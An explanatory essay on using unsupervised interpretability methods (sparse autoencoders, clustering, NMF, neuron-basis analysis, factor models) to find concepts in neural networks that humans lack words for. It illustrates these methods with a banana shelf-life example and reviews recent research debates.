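# Discovering concepts absent from human vocabulary with unsupervised interpretability

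## What it means for a network to hold a concept people have no word for

Unsupervised interpretability methods let researchers study what a trained neural network has learned without deciding beforehand what to look for. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a prediction, through layers of arithmetic. Engineers choose the data and the training procedure, but training sets the numbers inside the layers, and nobody specifies which patterns in the data the network should use. Some of these patterns match ideas people already have, but there may be others that people have no word for.

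Suppose a supermarket trains a network to predict, from a photograph of a banana, how many days the banana will keep. For each photograph, each layer computes a list of, say, 500 numbers, called the photograph's *activation* at that layer. "Bruised" is a *concept*, meaning a way of sorting bananas that also works on bananas nobody has photographed yet. To find out whether the activations carry information about bruising, a researcher labels a thousand photographs as bruised or not and trains a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the label from the 500 numbers. If the probe predicts well on photographs it wasn't trained on, the activations carry that information.

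An *unsupervised decomposition* starts from the same activations but uses no marks. It splits each activation into parts called *features*, drawn from a set shared by all the photographs. Each feature has a strength for every photograph. Feature 212 might be strong on forty photographs and zero on the rest. The researcher then compares the forty to see what they have in common, which may be a bruise, something nobody can put into words, or nothing.

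In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across contexts. By their account, only some concepts have a human description, and most research has focused on the ones people readily understand. They define "feature" more strictly than we did above, as something that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept and has a causal effect on the network's behaviour. Decomposition alone does not show that a component meets either condition.

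### Why a probe cannot find an unlabelled concept

Researchers can train a probe only for a property that somebody has already thought of and labelled in a set of examples. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes *f<sub>l</sub>(x)* for the activation of a network *f* at layer *l* on an input *x*. A probe is a second function, *g*, which maps *f<sub>l</sub>(x)* to a guess at some property *z*. Training *g* requires a set of inputs labelled with their correct values of *z*. Belinkov points out that this ties researchers to existing annotated datasets, which are often in English, and to properties they already believe relevant, which can bias their conclusions.

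*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that the definition has to be precise enough to produce good data, so probing finds only concepts "we were already looking for". Researchers have loosened this requirement but not removed it. Contrast-Consistent Search looks for a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones by requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to be consistent. It needs no truth labels, but someone still has to build a dataset with clear positive and negative cases. Belinkov mentions a study by Michael, Botha and Tenney that went further and learned clusters useful for predicting a given property. Some clusters matched known categories such as personhood, and others were categories that common datasets do not usually annotate.

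A probe can also pick up an unlabelled pattern by accident. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. One of its features separated the two kinds of text with an AUC of 0.82, meaning that it could tell which was which in 82% of random pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. But the feature responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. It could separate the texts because ChatGPT's samples tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. When the researchers ran an ordinary probe for machine-written text over 2.8 million tokens (word fragments) of general writing, it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

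So the probe had contained the unlabelled pattern all along, under the label "machine-written", but researchers found it only when they inspected what the probe responded to, prompted in this case by the sparse autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues also note that a probe can isolate only the most relevant coarse pattern, whereas a decomposition offers many separate patterns to inspect.

### Two overlapping sets

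In 2022, Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposed a diagram that much of this literature has adopted. It has two overlapping circles, H for what humans represent and M for what machines represent. The overlap, M∩H, contains what both represent, while H−M contains what only humans represent and M−H what only machines represent. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, reproduce the diagram and argue from it that people will need new words. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, use it to frame a search for new chess concepts. They think most interpretability research has tried to fit M into the overlap.

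The standard example of M−H is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move startled expert commentators, and AlphaGo won the game. Hewitt and colleagues make the reasonable guess that the move was based on some general pattern on the board that people have yet to work out. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman play: computing power, new reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. Any of these could produce a brilliant move, so superhuman performance alone does not establish that M−H contains anything.

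The circles' boundaries are also less definite than the drawing suggests. H depends on whose knowledge it includes, so a grandmaster's H is larger than a beginner's. H also grows when people learn a concept from a machine, which moves that concept into the overlap. Schut and colleagues include concepts, knowledge and capabilities in each circle, so M−H contains new connections between familiar concepts as well as new concepts.

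Hewitt and colleagues expect that even the concepts humans and networks seem to share will turn out on inspection to differ. When OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked the sentiment of a text, they called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather write *sentiment* with a subscript M, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. Kantamneni and colleagues found a small example of such a difference in a feature that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. On sentences translated into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not respond at all to the French phrase itself. The label "mentions of living rooms" therefore fits the feature in English but not in French. The test does not establish whether the network itself represents English and French living rooms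 separately or whether the autoencoder split a single concept.

### Five meanings of "unknown"

Researchers who report an unknown concept may mean quite different things by it, and the evidence they owe differs too.

In the mildest case, the concept is familiar but the investigator did not think of it. The full stops in ChatGPT's samples were an example, and a colleague with a longer checklist might have caught them. In the supermarket example, feature 212 might mark photographs taken under one shop's yellow lamp. Once somebody has noticed the lamp, they can use an ordinary probe to detect it.

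Sometimes people already have a concept but don't know that it predicts an outcome. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who understands surprise but may not know that surprise in a headline predicts how many people click on it. The concept is not in dispute here, so the evidence has to support the link, for instance through a test on fresh headlines.

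Other patterns have no word but can be described in a phrase, such as speckles concentrated near the stem. Peng and colleagues mention a feature for addition problems of roughly 40 plus roughly 50, a concept that anybody can understand although no dictionary lists it. How much phrases can describe is disputed. Hewitt and colleagues grant that existing words may be able to describe any concept, if at "long and cumbersome" length, and they compare this to describing a house each time instead of saying "house". The arithmetic that computes a feature describes it exactly, but is no use to a person looking at a new photograph, because a useful description has to be short enough for someone to apply.

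Where no such description exists, people may still be able to learn the pattern from examples. Most people can recognise a friend's voice on the telephone but could not write instructions that would let a stranger do the same. Schut and colleagues found it hard to label the concepts they extracted from the chess program AlphaZero without oversimplifying them, and taught them to four grandmasters through example positions. Because researchers have no adequate label to check against cases, they have to give people new cases and count how often their sorting matches the feature's, while controlling for the possibility that people have learned an easier pattern that usually coincides with it.

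The last possibility is a pattern that people cannot learn at all because they are incapable of representing it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes this sharply from the possibilities above, since humans may be able to understand, evaluate and use an idea they were unlikely to formulate once somebody presents it to them.

It is an open question whether networks hold concepts that people could never learn. Hewitt and colleagues discuss the view that larger models will converge on human concepts. They argue that a gap will remain because people will still be unable to reason about adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, seemingly meaningless change that drastically alters a network's output. This is weak evidence for unlearnable concepts. Adversarial examples show that a network responds to something people overlook, but people might be able to learn to spot it. The response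 may also be a malfunction with no reusable pattern behind it.

Better evidence would require a feature that sorts new inputs consistently and reappears when researchers repeat the decomposition, which guards against an artefact. Setting the feature to zero inside the network should change the output, which would show that the network uses it. A second machine should be able to learn the pattern from a set of examples, which would show that the examples contain enough information. Schut and colleagues ran a test of this sort, teaching candidate concepts to another AI agent before they involved any grandmaster. Finally, capable and motivated people, given the same examples with feedback and plenty of time, would have to do no better than chance, while people with the same training succeeded on a comparison pattern.

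If people failed to learn a concept, that result would hold only for the training and presentation used. For example, people can't add up the brightness of three thousand scattered pixels by eye, but a rule that does this is easy to state and trivial to apply with a computer. Failing to learn the rule shows a limit of perception, so it would be a mistake to call the rule inconceivable. Each serious attempt that fails makes it more plausible that a concept is unlearnable, but such failures cannot prove it.

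### Discovering concepts and acting on them

The distinction between known and unknown concepts became prominent in a debate over whether sparse autoencoders are useful. Two large evaluations in early 2025 found that simpler methods outperformed them, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would deprioritize research on them. Peng and colleagues replied that both evaluations had tested the wrong thing. In each, the concept was an input that the researcher named before using a method to detect it in a text or to make a model write about it. They argue that sparse autoencoders are strong at tasks where the concept is the output, such as finding which qualities of a headline predict clicks.

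In the first evaluation, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. Some probes used the raw activations. Others used the 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. To imitate a practitioner's choice, the researchers picked the best method for each task on validation data and scored it on separate test data, once with the autoencoder probes among the options and once without them. With ample, balanced data, the autoencoder probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them slightly lowered average performance. Including them didn't improve overall performance when examples were scarce or classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons,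 they did no better than ordinary logistic regression when labels were noisy or when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. The researchers did not conclude that sparse autoencoders are useless for other purposes.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma models. The concepts came from labels that an automatic pipeline had already attached to autoencoder features, and a language model wrote texts with and without each concept. To test steering, they increased the feature's activation inside the model, and another language model graded the resulting text from 0 to 2 on whether it was fluent, followed the instruction and expressed the concept. The results below are averages over the four layers.

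| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between the average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows matter most for discovery. When Wu and colleagues ignored the existing labels and searched for the feature that best matched their examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Much of the low score therefore came from labels that described their features badly. Wu and colleagues say the automatic labels lean towards single words and miss more abstract ideas.

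Later work narrowed the gap in steering as well. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (*SAEs Are Good for Steering*, 2025) closed most of it by choosing features for their influence on the model's output instead of for the texts that activate them. Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) relabelled features by matching them to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts. Their method performed almost as well as a standard fine-tuning method, but still worse than a plain prompt. Because it relies on existing tags, it makes features more useful for familiar concepts but doesn't help with a feature that matches no tag.

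Peng and colleagues give two reasons to expect the negative results. An autoencoder's reconstruction of an activation contains less information than the activation itself, so a probe on the original has an advantage. Developers also train language models to follow instructions, which makes a prompt hard to beat. Neither reason counts against using the features as a list of candidate concepts. A feature that detects its concept unreliably is also a concern for discovery, but Peng and colleagues have a good answer. Once a feature has suggested a concept, the researcher can label data for that concept directly and test the hypothesis on those labels, without using the activations.

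That answer works only if the concept can be described in words. Peng and colleagues define a concept through its natural-language description, and by "unknown" they mean that the researcher could not have specified beforehand which concept answers the question. Their argument therefore covers familiar concepts that nobody thought to test, familiar quantities with an unsuspected effect, and patterns that have no name but can be described in a phrase. It does not cover patterns that people can learn only from examples, or cannot learn at all. The usual way to score a feature's interpretability is to have a language model apply the feature's description to new texts, then check whether the results match the feature's activations. A real pattern that nobody can describe and a feature that corresponds to nothing would both score badly on that test.

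## How decompositions produce candidate concepts

Sparse autoencoders dominate the current debate, but simpler and older methods also split activations into features without using labels. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for explaining language models, lists four steps that these methods share. A researcher cuts the network at some layer and records its activations for every input in a dataset, fits a decomposition to those activations, tries to describe each feature, and estimates how much each feature contributes to the network's output.

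In the supermarket example, the recording step produces a table with 500 columns and one row for each photograph. The methods have different rules for how parts can combine to form a row.

### Clustering

K-means clustering sorts the activations into *k* groups, where the researcher chooses *k*. Each group has a centre, which is also a list of 500 numbers. The algorithm starts from arbitrary centres and assigns each activation to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of the activations assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. This reduces the total squared distance between the activations and their centres:

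Σ<sub>n</sub> ‖*x<sub>n</sub>* − *c*<sub>g(n)</sub>‖²

Here *x<sub>n</sub>* is the activation of photograph *n*, and *c*<sub>g(n)</sub> is the centre of its group. In effect, every photograph has a strength of 1 on one feature and 0 on all the others.

K-means works well for categories that exclude one another, such as varieties of banana, and some researchers have used it to sort images of tissue. It works badly for properties that can occur together. If a photograph shows a bruised banana under a yellow lamp, k-means has to group it with the bruised bananas, group it with the yellow-lit ones, or create a group for the combination. Ten independent yes-or-no properties have 1,024 combinations, so there may well be no group that corresponds to any one of the ten.

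K-means also depends on distance, and the largest differences between activations may have nothing to do with the pattern of interest. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *The Geometry of Concepts* when they clustered the differences between pairs of vectors from the language model Gemma-2-2b. If the model represents "the capital of" as a fixed shift, the step from Austria to Vienna should be roughly parallel to the step from Switzerland to Bern, and k-means should group the two steps together. Their first search, which used the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, found mostly noise. In the model's own activations, one cause was word length, since "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. Removing such distractions made the parallels much clearer. However, they worked out what to remove using word pairs whose relations other researchers had already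 catalogued, and nobody has such a list for an unfamiliar relation.

### Non-negative matrix factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows a photograph to have several features at once. It approximates the whole table of activations, *A*, as the product of two smaller tables:

*A* ≈ *UV*, with every number in *U* and *V* at least zero

Each row of *V* is a part, written as a list of 500 numbers, and *U* contains the strength of each part in each photograph. The algorithm minimises the squared error ‖*A* − *UV*‖² while keeping every number in *U* and *V* at or above zero. It typically adjusts *U* with *V* fixed, then *V* with *U* fixed.

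Suppose activations had only three numbers and the algorithm found the parts (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). A photograph with strengths of 1 and 2 would have the activation (2, 0, 1) + 2 × (0, 3, 1) = (2, 6, 3). Because parts can only add up and never cancel, they are often easy to recognise as pieces of a whole. But NMF cannot return a pattern that raises some numbers and lowers others. It also requires activations without negative numbers, and many layers produce negative ones. Semi-NMF, a variant that Poché and colleagues include in their library, allows negative numbers in the parts but not in the strengths.

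Researchers normally ask NMF for fewer parts than there are numbers in each activation. If each activation has 500 numbers and NMF is allowed 500 parts, each part could be one column of the table, and the product would rebuild the table perfectly without revealing anything. When a network tracks thousands of patterns in those 500 numbers, finding them therefore requires some restriction other than a limit on the number of parts.

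### Superposition

Superposition is the idea that networks represent more patterns than they have dimensions. In 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* described it as a hypothesis about why single neurons often respond in several unrelated contexts. Under this hypothesis, a network assigns patterns to directions rather than to individual neurons, and it uses more directions than it has dimensions (an "overcomplete" set).

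It is easiest to see how this could work in a plane, where an activation has only two numbers. A plane has room for two perpendicular directions. To fit in three patterns, a network could spread three directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

*d*<sub>1</sub> = (1, 0), *d*<sub>2</sub> = (−0.5, 0.87), *d*<sub>3</sub> = (−0.5, −0.87)

We measure how strongly a direction is present by multiplying the activation by the direction, number by number, and adding the results. If only the first pattern is present, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). The readings are 1 for *d*<sub>1</sub> and −0.5 for the other two, and setting negative readings to zero recovers the pattern exactly. But if the first two patterns occur together, both at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the reading for each is 0.5, half its true strength. If all three occur at equal strength, they cancel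 out and the activation is (0, 0).

So the arrangement works only if the patterns are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. It works better with more dimensions because two random directions in 500 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.04, compared with 0.5 here. This leaves room for thousands of directions that interfere with each other only slightly.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from the activations alone. It has two parts: an encoder, which turns an activation *x* into a long list of strengths *z*, and a decoder, which turns the strengths back into an approximate activation *x̂*. Peng and colleagues give the formulas for a common design:

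*z* = ReLU(TopK(*W*<sub>enc</sub>(*x* − *b*<sub>pre</sub>) + *b*<sub>enc</sub>))

*x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

The *W*s are tables of numbers and the *b*s are offsets. The encoder computes one reading for each direction in the dictionary. TopK keeps the *k* largest readings and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative readings to zero. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is one of the dictionary's directions, so *x̂* is the sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its reading, plus an offset. Training adjusts the *W*s and *b*s to reduce the reconstruction loss, ‖*x̂* − *x*‖².

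Other designs leave out TopK and add a penalty on the total of the strengths, called an L1 penalty:

loss = ‖*x̂* − *x*‖² + λ‖*z*‖<sub>1</sub>

A larger λ forces more strengths to zero. The penalty lets the autoencoder use more features on complicated inputs than on simple ones, whereas TopK allows the same number for both. But the penalty also shrinks the strengths of the features that remain.

We can apply a dictionary made of the three directions above to the activation (−1, 1.7), allowing one direction to be active. To keep the arithmetic simple, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder and there are no offsets.

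| Direction | Reading | Strength after TopK with *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *d*<sub>1</sub> = (1, 0) | −1.00 | 0 |
| *d*<sub>2</sub> = (−0.5, 0.87) | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| *d*<sub>3</sub> = (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.97 | 0 |

The autoencoder chooses *d*<sub>2</sub> and rebuilds the activation as 1.97 × (−0.5, 0.87), or about (−0.99, 1.71), which is very close to the original. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.4 instead of TopK, the best strength would be 1.77 and the rebuilt activation would be (−0.89, 1.53). K-means with its centres at the same three points would also choose *d*<sub>2</sub>, but it has no strengths, so it would rebuild the activation as (−0.5, 0.87). The closest NMF could get is (0, 1.7), because it cannot produce the −1.

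Real dictionaries are far larger. Li and colleagues studied one for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2b that has about 16,000 features, with an average of 41 active on each token.

Li and colleagues also explain that this works only if the network represents each pattern as a single direction, combines patterns by adding them, and uses only a few at once. Where these assumptions fail, a sparse autoencoder may miss a pattern or split it into pieces. A sparsity rule penalises a pattern that is present to some degree in nearly every input, such as the overall brightness of a photograph. Other researchers have found that language models arrange the days of the week in a ring, and that several autoencoder features together may reconstruct such a shape. If the days of the week were unfamiliar to us, we might see several puzzling features and not realise that they belonged to one concept.

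Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argues against the straight-line assumption more directly. He trained a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a language model's activations, to produce a different behaviour at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steered the model towards a different task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated third task. If directions simply stood for concepts, increasing a vector's strength should have produced more of the same concept, and adding two vectors should have produced both concepts.

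Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave this way, so the experiments do not measure how often ordinary text produces anything similar. He replies to this objection that nobody has given a good reason to call an autoencoder's directions more natural than his. I think his result shows that we cannot assume a direction means the same thing at every strength, but not that dictionaries usually fail. Researchers who describe a feature from its strongest examples should therefore also look at its weaker ones.

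### Picking a handful out of thousands

Nobody can study 16,000 features closely, so researchers need a way to choose among them. They can choose before anybody has described the features, which makes this step useful for unfamiliar concepts.

One way to find candidate concepts is to correlate each feature's strength with an outcome. The supermarket could record how many days each banana lasted and rank the features by how well they predict it. The search for headline qualities that predict clicks worked this way. Some features will match the outcome by chance. Even if none of 16,000 features were connected to it, about 800 would pass a test with a one-in-twenty false alarm rate, so researchers need to repeat the test on new data. A correlation that holds up may still be indirect, for instance if the shop with the yellow lamp happens to sell older bananas.

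Gradient attribution answers a different question, namely which features the network uses to produce its own output. The gradient of the output *y* with respect to a feature's strength *z<sub>i</sub>* is the rate at which *y* changes as *z<sub>i</sub>* changes slightly. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of the feature's contribution:

contribution of feature *i* ≈ *z<sub>i</sub>* × ∂*y*/∂*z<sub>i</sub>*

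If feature 212 has a strength of 3 on some photograph, and each extra unit lowers the predicted shelf life by 0.4 days, then the feature takes about 1.2 days off the prediction. This estimates how much the prediction would change if a researcher set the feature to zero. The estimate takes little compute because one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the features at once, but it assumes that the rate stays constant down to zero. Researchers can check the few top-ranked features by ablating them.

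The two rankings may differ. If a feature predicts how long bananas keep but has no effect on the network's output, the network contains that information but does not use it. A feature that strongly affects the output but is unrelated to real shelf life may be an error in the network. Researchers can also start from a contrast that interests them, as Schut and colleagues did when they derived chess concepts from AlphaZero's search.

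A single feature may also be the wrong unit for a candidate concept. Li and colleagues grouped the features of Gemma-2-2b by how often they were active within the same 256 tokens, without using the features' directions. Features for mathematics and computer code formed one group, and their directions were also close together. Li and colleagues take this as a reason to ask whether individual features are the most natural unit to study.

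### Do researchers need a dictionary at all?

In late 2026, several researchers argued that a network's neurons already provide a usable decomposition. These neurons are the individual units in a language model's MLP blocks, which alternate with blocks that move information between words. Each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the total. A sparse autoencoder's decoder does the same arithmetic, but its vectors come from a second round of training.

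Researchers turned to dictionaries because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Anthropic (2023) argued for dictionaries using the example of a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One explanation for such neurons was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons for the patterns it represents has to use each neuron for several unrelated patterns.

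In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that he and others misread this evidence. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. He also retrained Inception v1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the retrained network. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated things together.

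For language models, Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He counts each neuron's positive and negative values separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. He warns that the figures depend on how many weak responses are counted and on what counts as a single thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He thinks most apparent mixtures arise as a neuron grows new branches during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

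Goodfire then studied another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron values to zero on each pass raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and a judge model used them to tell text on which a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because, as Peng and colleagues point out, even a generic description may separate a feature's strongest texts from random ones. A harder test was to ablate a neuron and replace its values with ones guessed from its description. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage, at least where the neuron fired strongly.

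Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) measured what a neuron adds to a model's output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper. An automatic description of the texts that activate this neuron did not mention John. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Each fact was spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented something related to it.

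These results fit with earlier work. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Using gradient attribution, they could narrow a behaviour down to about a hundred neurons that control it.

Others have disagreed. The news report on Cammarata's essay quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center as writing that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models, holding the rise in loss at 2.9%. On each token, larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if each of those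 neurons had a clear description, explaining one token in the largest model would require reading about 286,000 descriptions, which is more than anyone could read.

The same test raised a doubt about selectivity. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. Neurons in these subnetworks can look selective because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other models of this type, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with k-means instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire used.

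Both sides may also be right about different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression, but not in the neurons. On this view, sparse autoencoders would still be useful for decomposing the residual stream, as many do, including the one that Li and colleagues studied.

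Neurons have a clear advantage in the search for unfamiliar concepts because an odd neuron cannot be an artefact of the decomposition. Two researchers who study the same network will always find the same neurons. Dictionary features, by contrast, depend on choices such as the dictionary's size and sparsity, and a second training run may not return the same ones.

However, the 2026 measurements mostly show that people can describe what neurons do, which is evidence about familiar concepts. Shone and Dunlap interpret a neuron's output through the words it makes the model more likely to produce, as with "John", so a contribution that corresponds to no word would be hard to detect. Cammarata's 2–4% of poles that are not yet understood are a more promising place to look. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and therefore about 3.3 million poles, so this share would be between 65,000 and 130,000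 poles. Some will be noise, and others will turn out to be familiar on closer inspection, as the cat-and-car neuron may have done.

The replacement test that Tigges and colleagues used could help sort through them. If ablating a neuron harms the model's predictions, and substituting values guessed from the best available description repairs little of the harm, the neuron is doing something the description leaves out. This test would still miss any concept that exists only as a combination of neurons, none of which looks unusual by itself. Finding those concepts would require a method that searches for combinations, such as the decompositions above.

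## When a decomposition recovers something real: the mathematical results

A sparse autoencoder returns a dictionary whatever data it receives. If a very different dictionary would rebuild the activations equally well, a researcher has little reason to treat the first one's features as parts of the network. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if the data allow only one answer. If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, we cannot tell what they are, and measuring the sum more precisely does not help. If we also know that they differ by 4, they must be 7 and 3, though we still cannot tell which comes first. Researchers usually accept ambiguity of this kind, and call a decomposition unique if all the possible answers agree except in the order and scale of their components.

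### Rotation

The classic example of a model that is not identifiable comes from factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden quantities called factors:

*x* = Λ*ξ* + *ε*

Here *x* is the list of measurements, *ξ* is the list of factors, Λ is a table of *loadings* that gives each factor's effect on each measurement, and *ε* is noise. Suppose the supermarket takes four measurements of every banana, which depend on two unrelated factors, ripeness and size. Every measurement and factor has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The last two columns of the table describe the same bananas with different factors, A = 0.71 × ripeness + 0.71 × size and B = 0.71 × size − 0.71 × ripeness.

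| Measurement | Ripeness | Size | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softness | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Brown spots | 0.6 | 0 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Length | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Weight | 0 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

A banana with a ripeness of 1 and a size of 0 has A = 0.71 and B = −0.71. The original loadings predict a softness of 0.8. The new ones predict 0.57 × 0.71 + (−0.57) × (−0.71), which also equals 0.8, apart from rounding error. The two versions give the same prediction for every banana and every measurement.

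The same trick works with any orthogonal matrix *Q*, which is a table of numbers that rotates or reflects the factors without stretching them. Multiplying *Q* by its transpose *Q*<sup>T</sup> gives the identity, so

Λ*ξ* = (Λ*Q*)(*Q*<sup>T</sup>*ξ*)

The new loadings Λ*Q* and the new factors *Q*<sup>T</sup>*ξ* fit exactly as well as the old ones. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, add that the new factors also satisfy the model's assumptions if the original ones were independent and Gaussian (followed a bell curve). A cloud of points with two such coordinates is round, so it looks the same from every angle. Infinitely many tables of loadings are therefore equally likely, and measuring more bananas would not narrow them down.

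Most people would still choose ripeness and size over A and B, partly because they already have those two concepts. Somebody who had never thought about ripeness would not have that reason.

### Factor indeterminacy

Even if a further rule fixes the rotation, so that everyone agrees on the loadings, the factors themselves may still be uncertain. In the example, the model explains four measurements of a banana by six unknown numbers (two factors and four noise terms). Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, traces this problem to Wilson, who pointed out in a review of a 1927 book on general intelligence that several different factors could play the same role.

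Let *ξ̂* be the best estimate of a factor from the measurements, and let *R*² be the share of the factor's variance that it captures. The remaining 1 − *R*² must come from something unrelated to all the measurements. Any random quantity *s* with a variance of 1 will do, provided it is unrelated to them, and we can either add it or subtract it:

*ξ*′ = *ξ̂* + √(1 − *R*²) *s*

*ξ*″ = *ξ̂* − √(1 − *R*²) *s*

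Both versions have the required variance, *R*² + (1 − *R*²) = 1, and both relate to the measurements exactly as the model specifies. Their correlation with each other is *R*² − (1 − *R*²), or 2*R*² − 1. This is Guttman's bound, the lowest possible correlation between two equally valid versions of a factor.

If each measurement shares a fifth of its variance with the factor and has its own independent noise, then *p* measurements give *R*² = *p*/(*p* + 4), so adding measurements raises the bound.

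| *R*² | Measurements needed | Lowest correlation between two valid versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 76 | 0.9 |

When *R*² is 0.5, the best estimate of the factor has a correlation of 0.71 with it, but two valid versions of the factor can be uncorrelated with each other. Below 0.5, they can even be negatively correlated. Researchers usually name a factor by reading its loadings, but Peeters points out that the same loadings are compatible with all of these versions, so they don't determine what the factor means.

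The statistician David Bartholomew thought this was ordinary uncertainty, which researchers should report like any other. Peeters agrees that they should report it but denies that this solves the problem, because the best estimate of the factor does not behave as the model says the factor does. For example, the estimate's variance is *R*² instead of 1. The disagreement makes little practical difference for an unfamiliar factor, because on either view a low *R*² means that the measurements don't determine which bananas score high.

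Peeters connects this old problem to autoencoders by treating the factor model as a simple linear autoencoder. In a *variational* autoencoder, the encoder produces a range of plausible values for each hidden quantity. Sometimes seeing the input doesn't narrow this range. Engineers call this failure posterior collapse and often blame it on the training method. Peeters argues that it reflects factor indeterminacy, with *R*² at or near zero, and can therefore occur however well the training goes.

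Peeters also proves that the indeterminacy shrinks to zero as the number of measurements goes to infinity. The proof assumes that the linear model is correct and that the rotation is already fixed. The number of factors must stay finite, and the number of measurements that reflect each factor must grow in proportion to the total. A thousand extra measurements of a banana's size would therefore not reduce the indeterminacy in its ripeness. The measurements of each factor can be weak, but their strength relative to the noise must not shrink towards zero.

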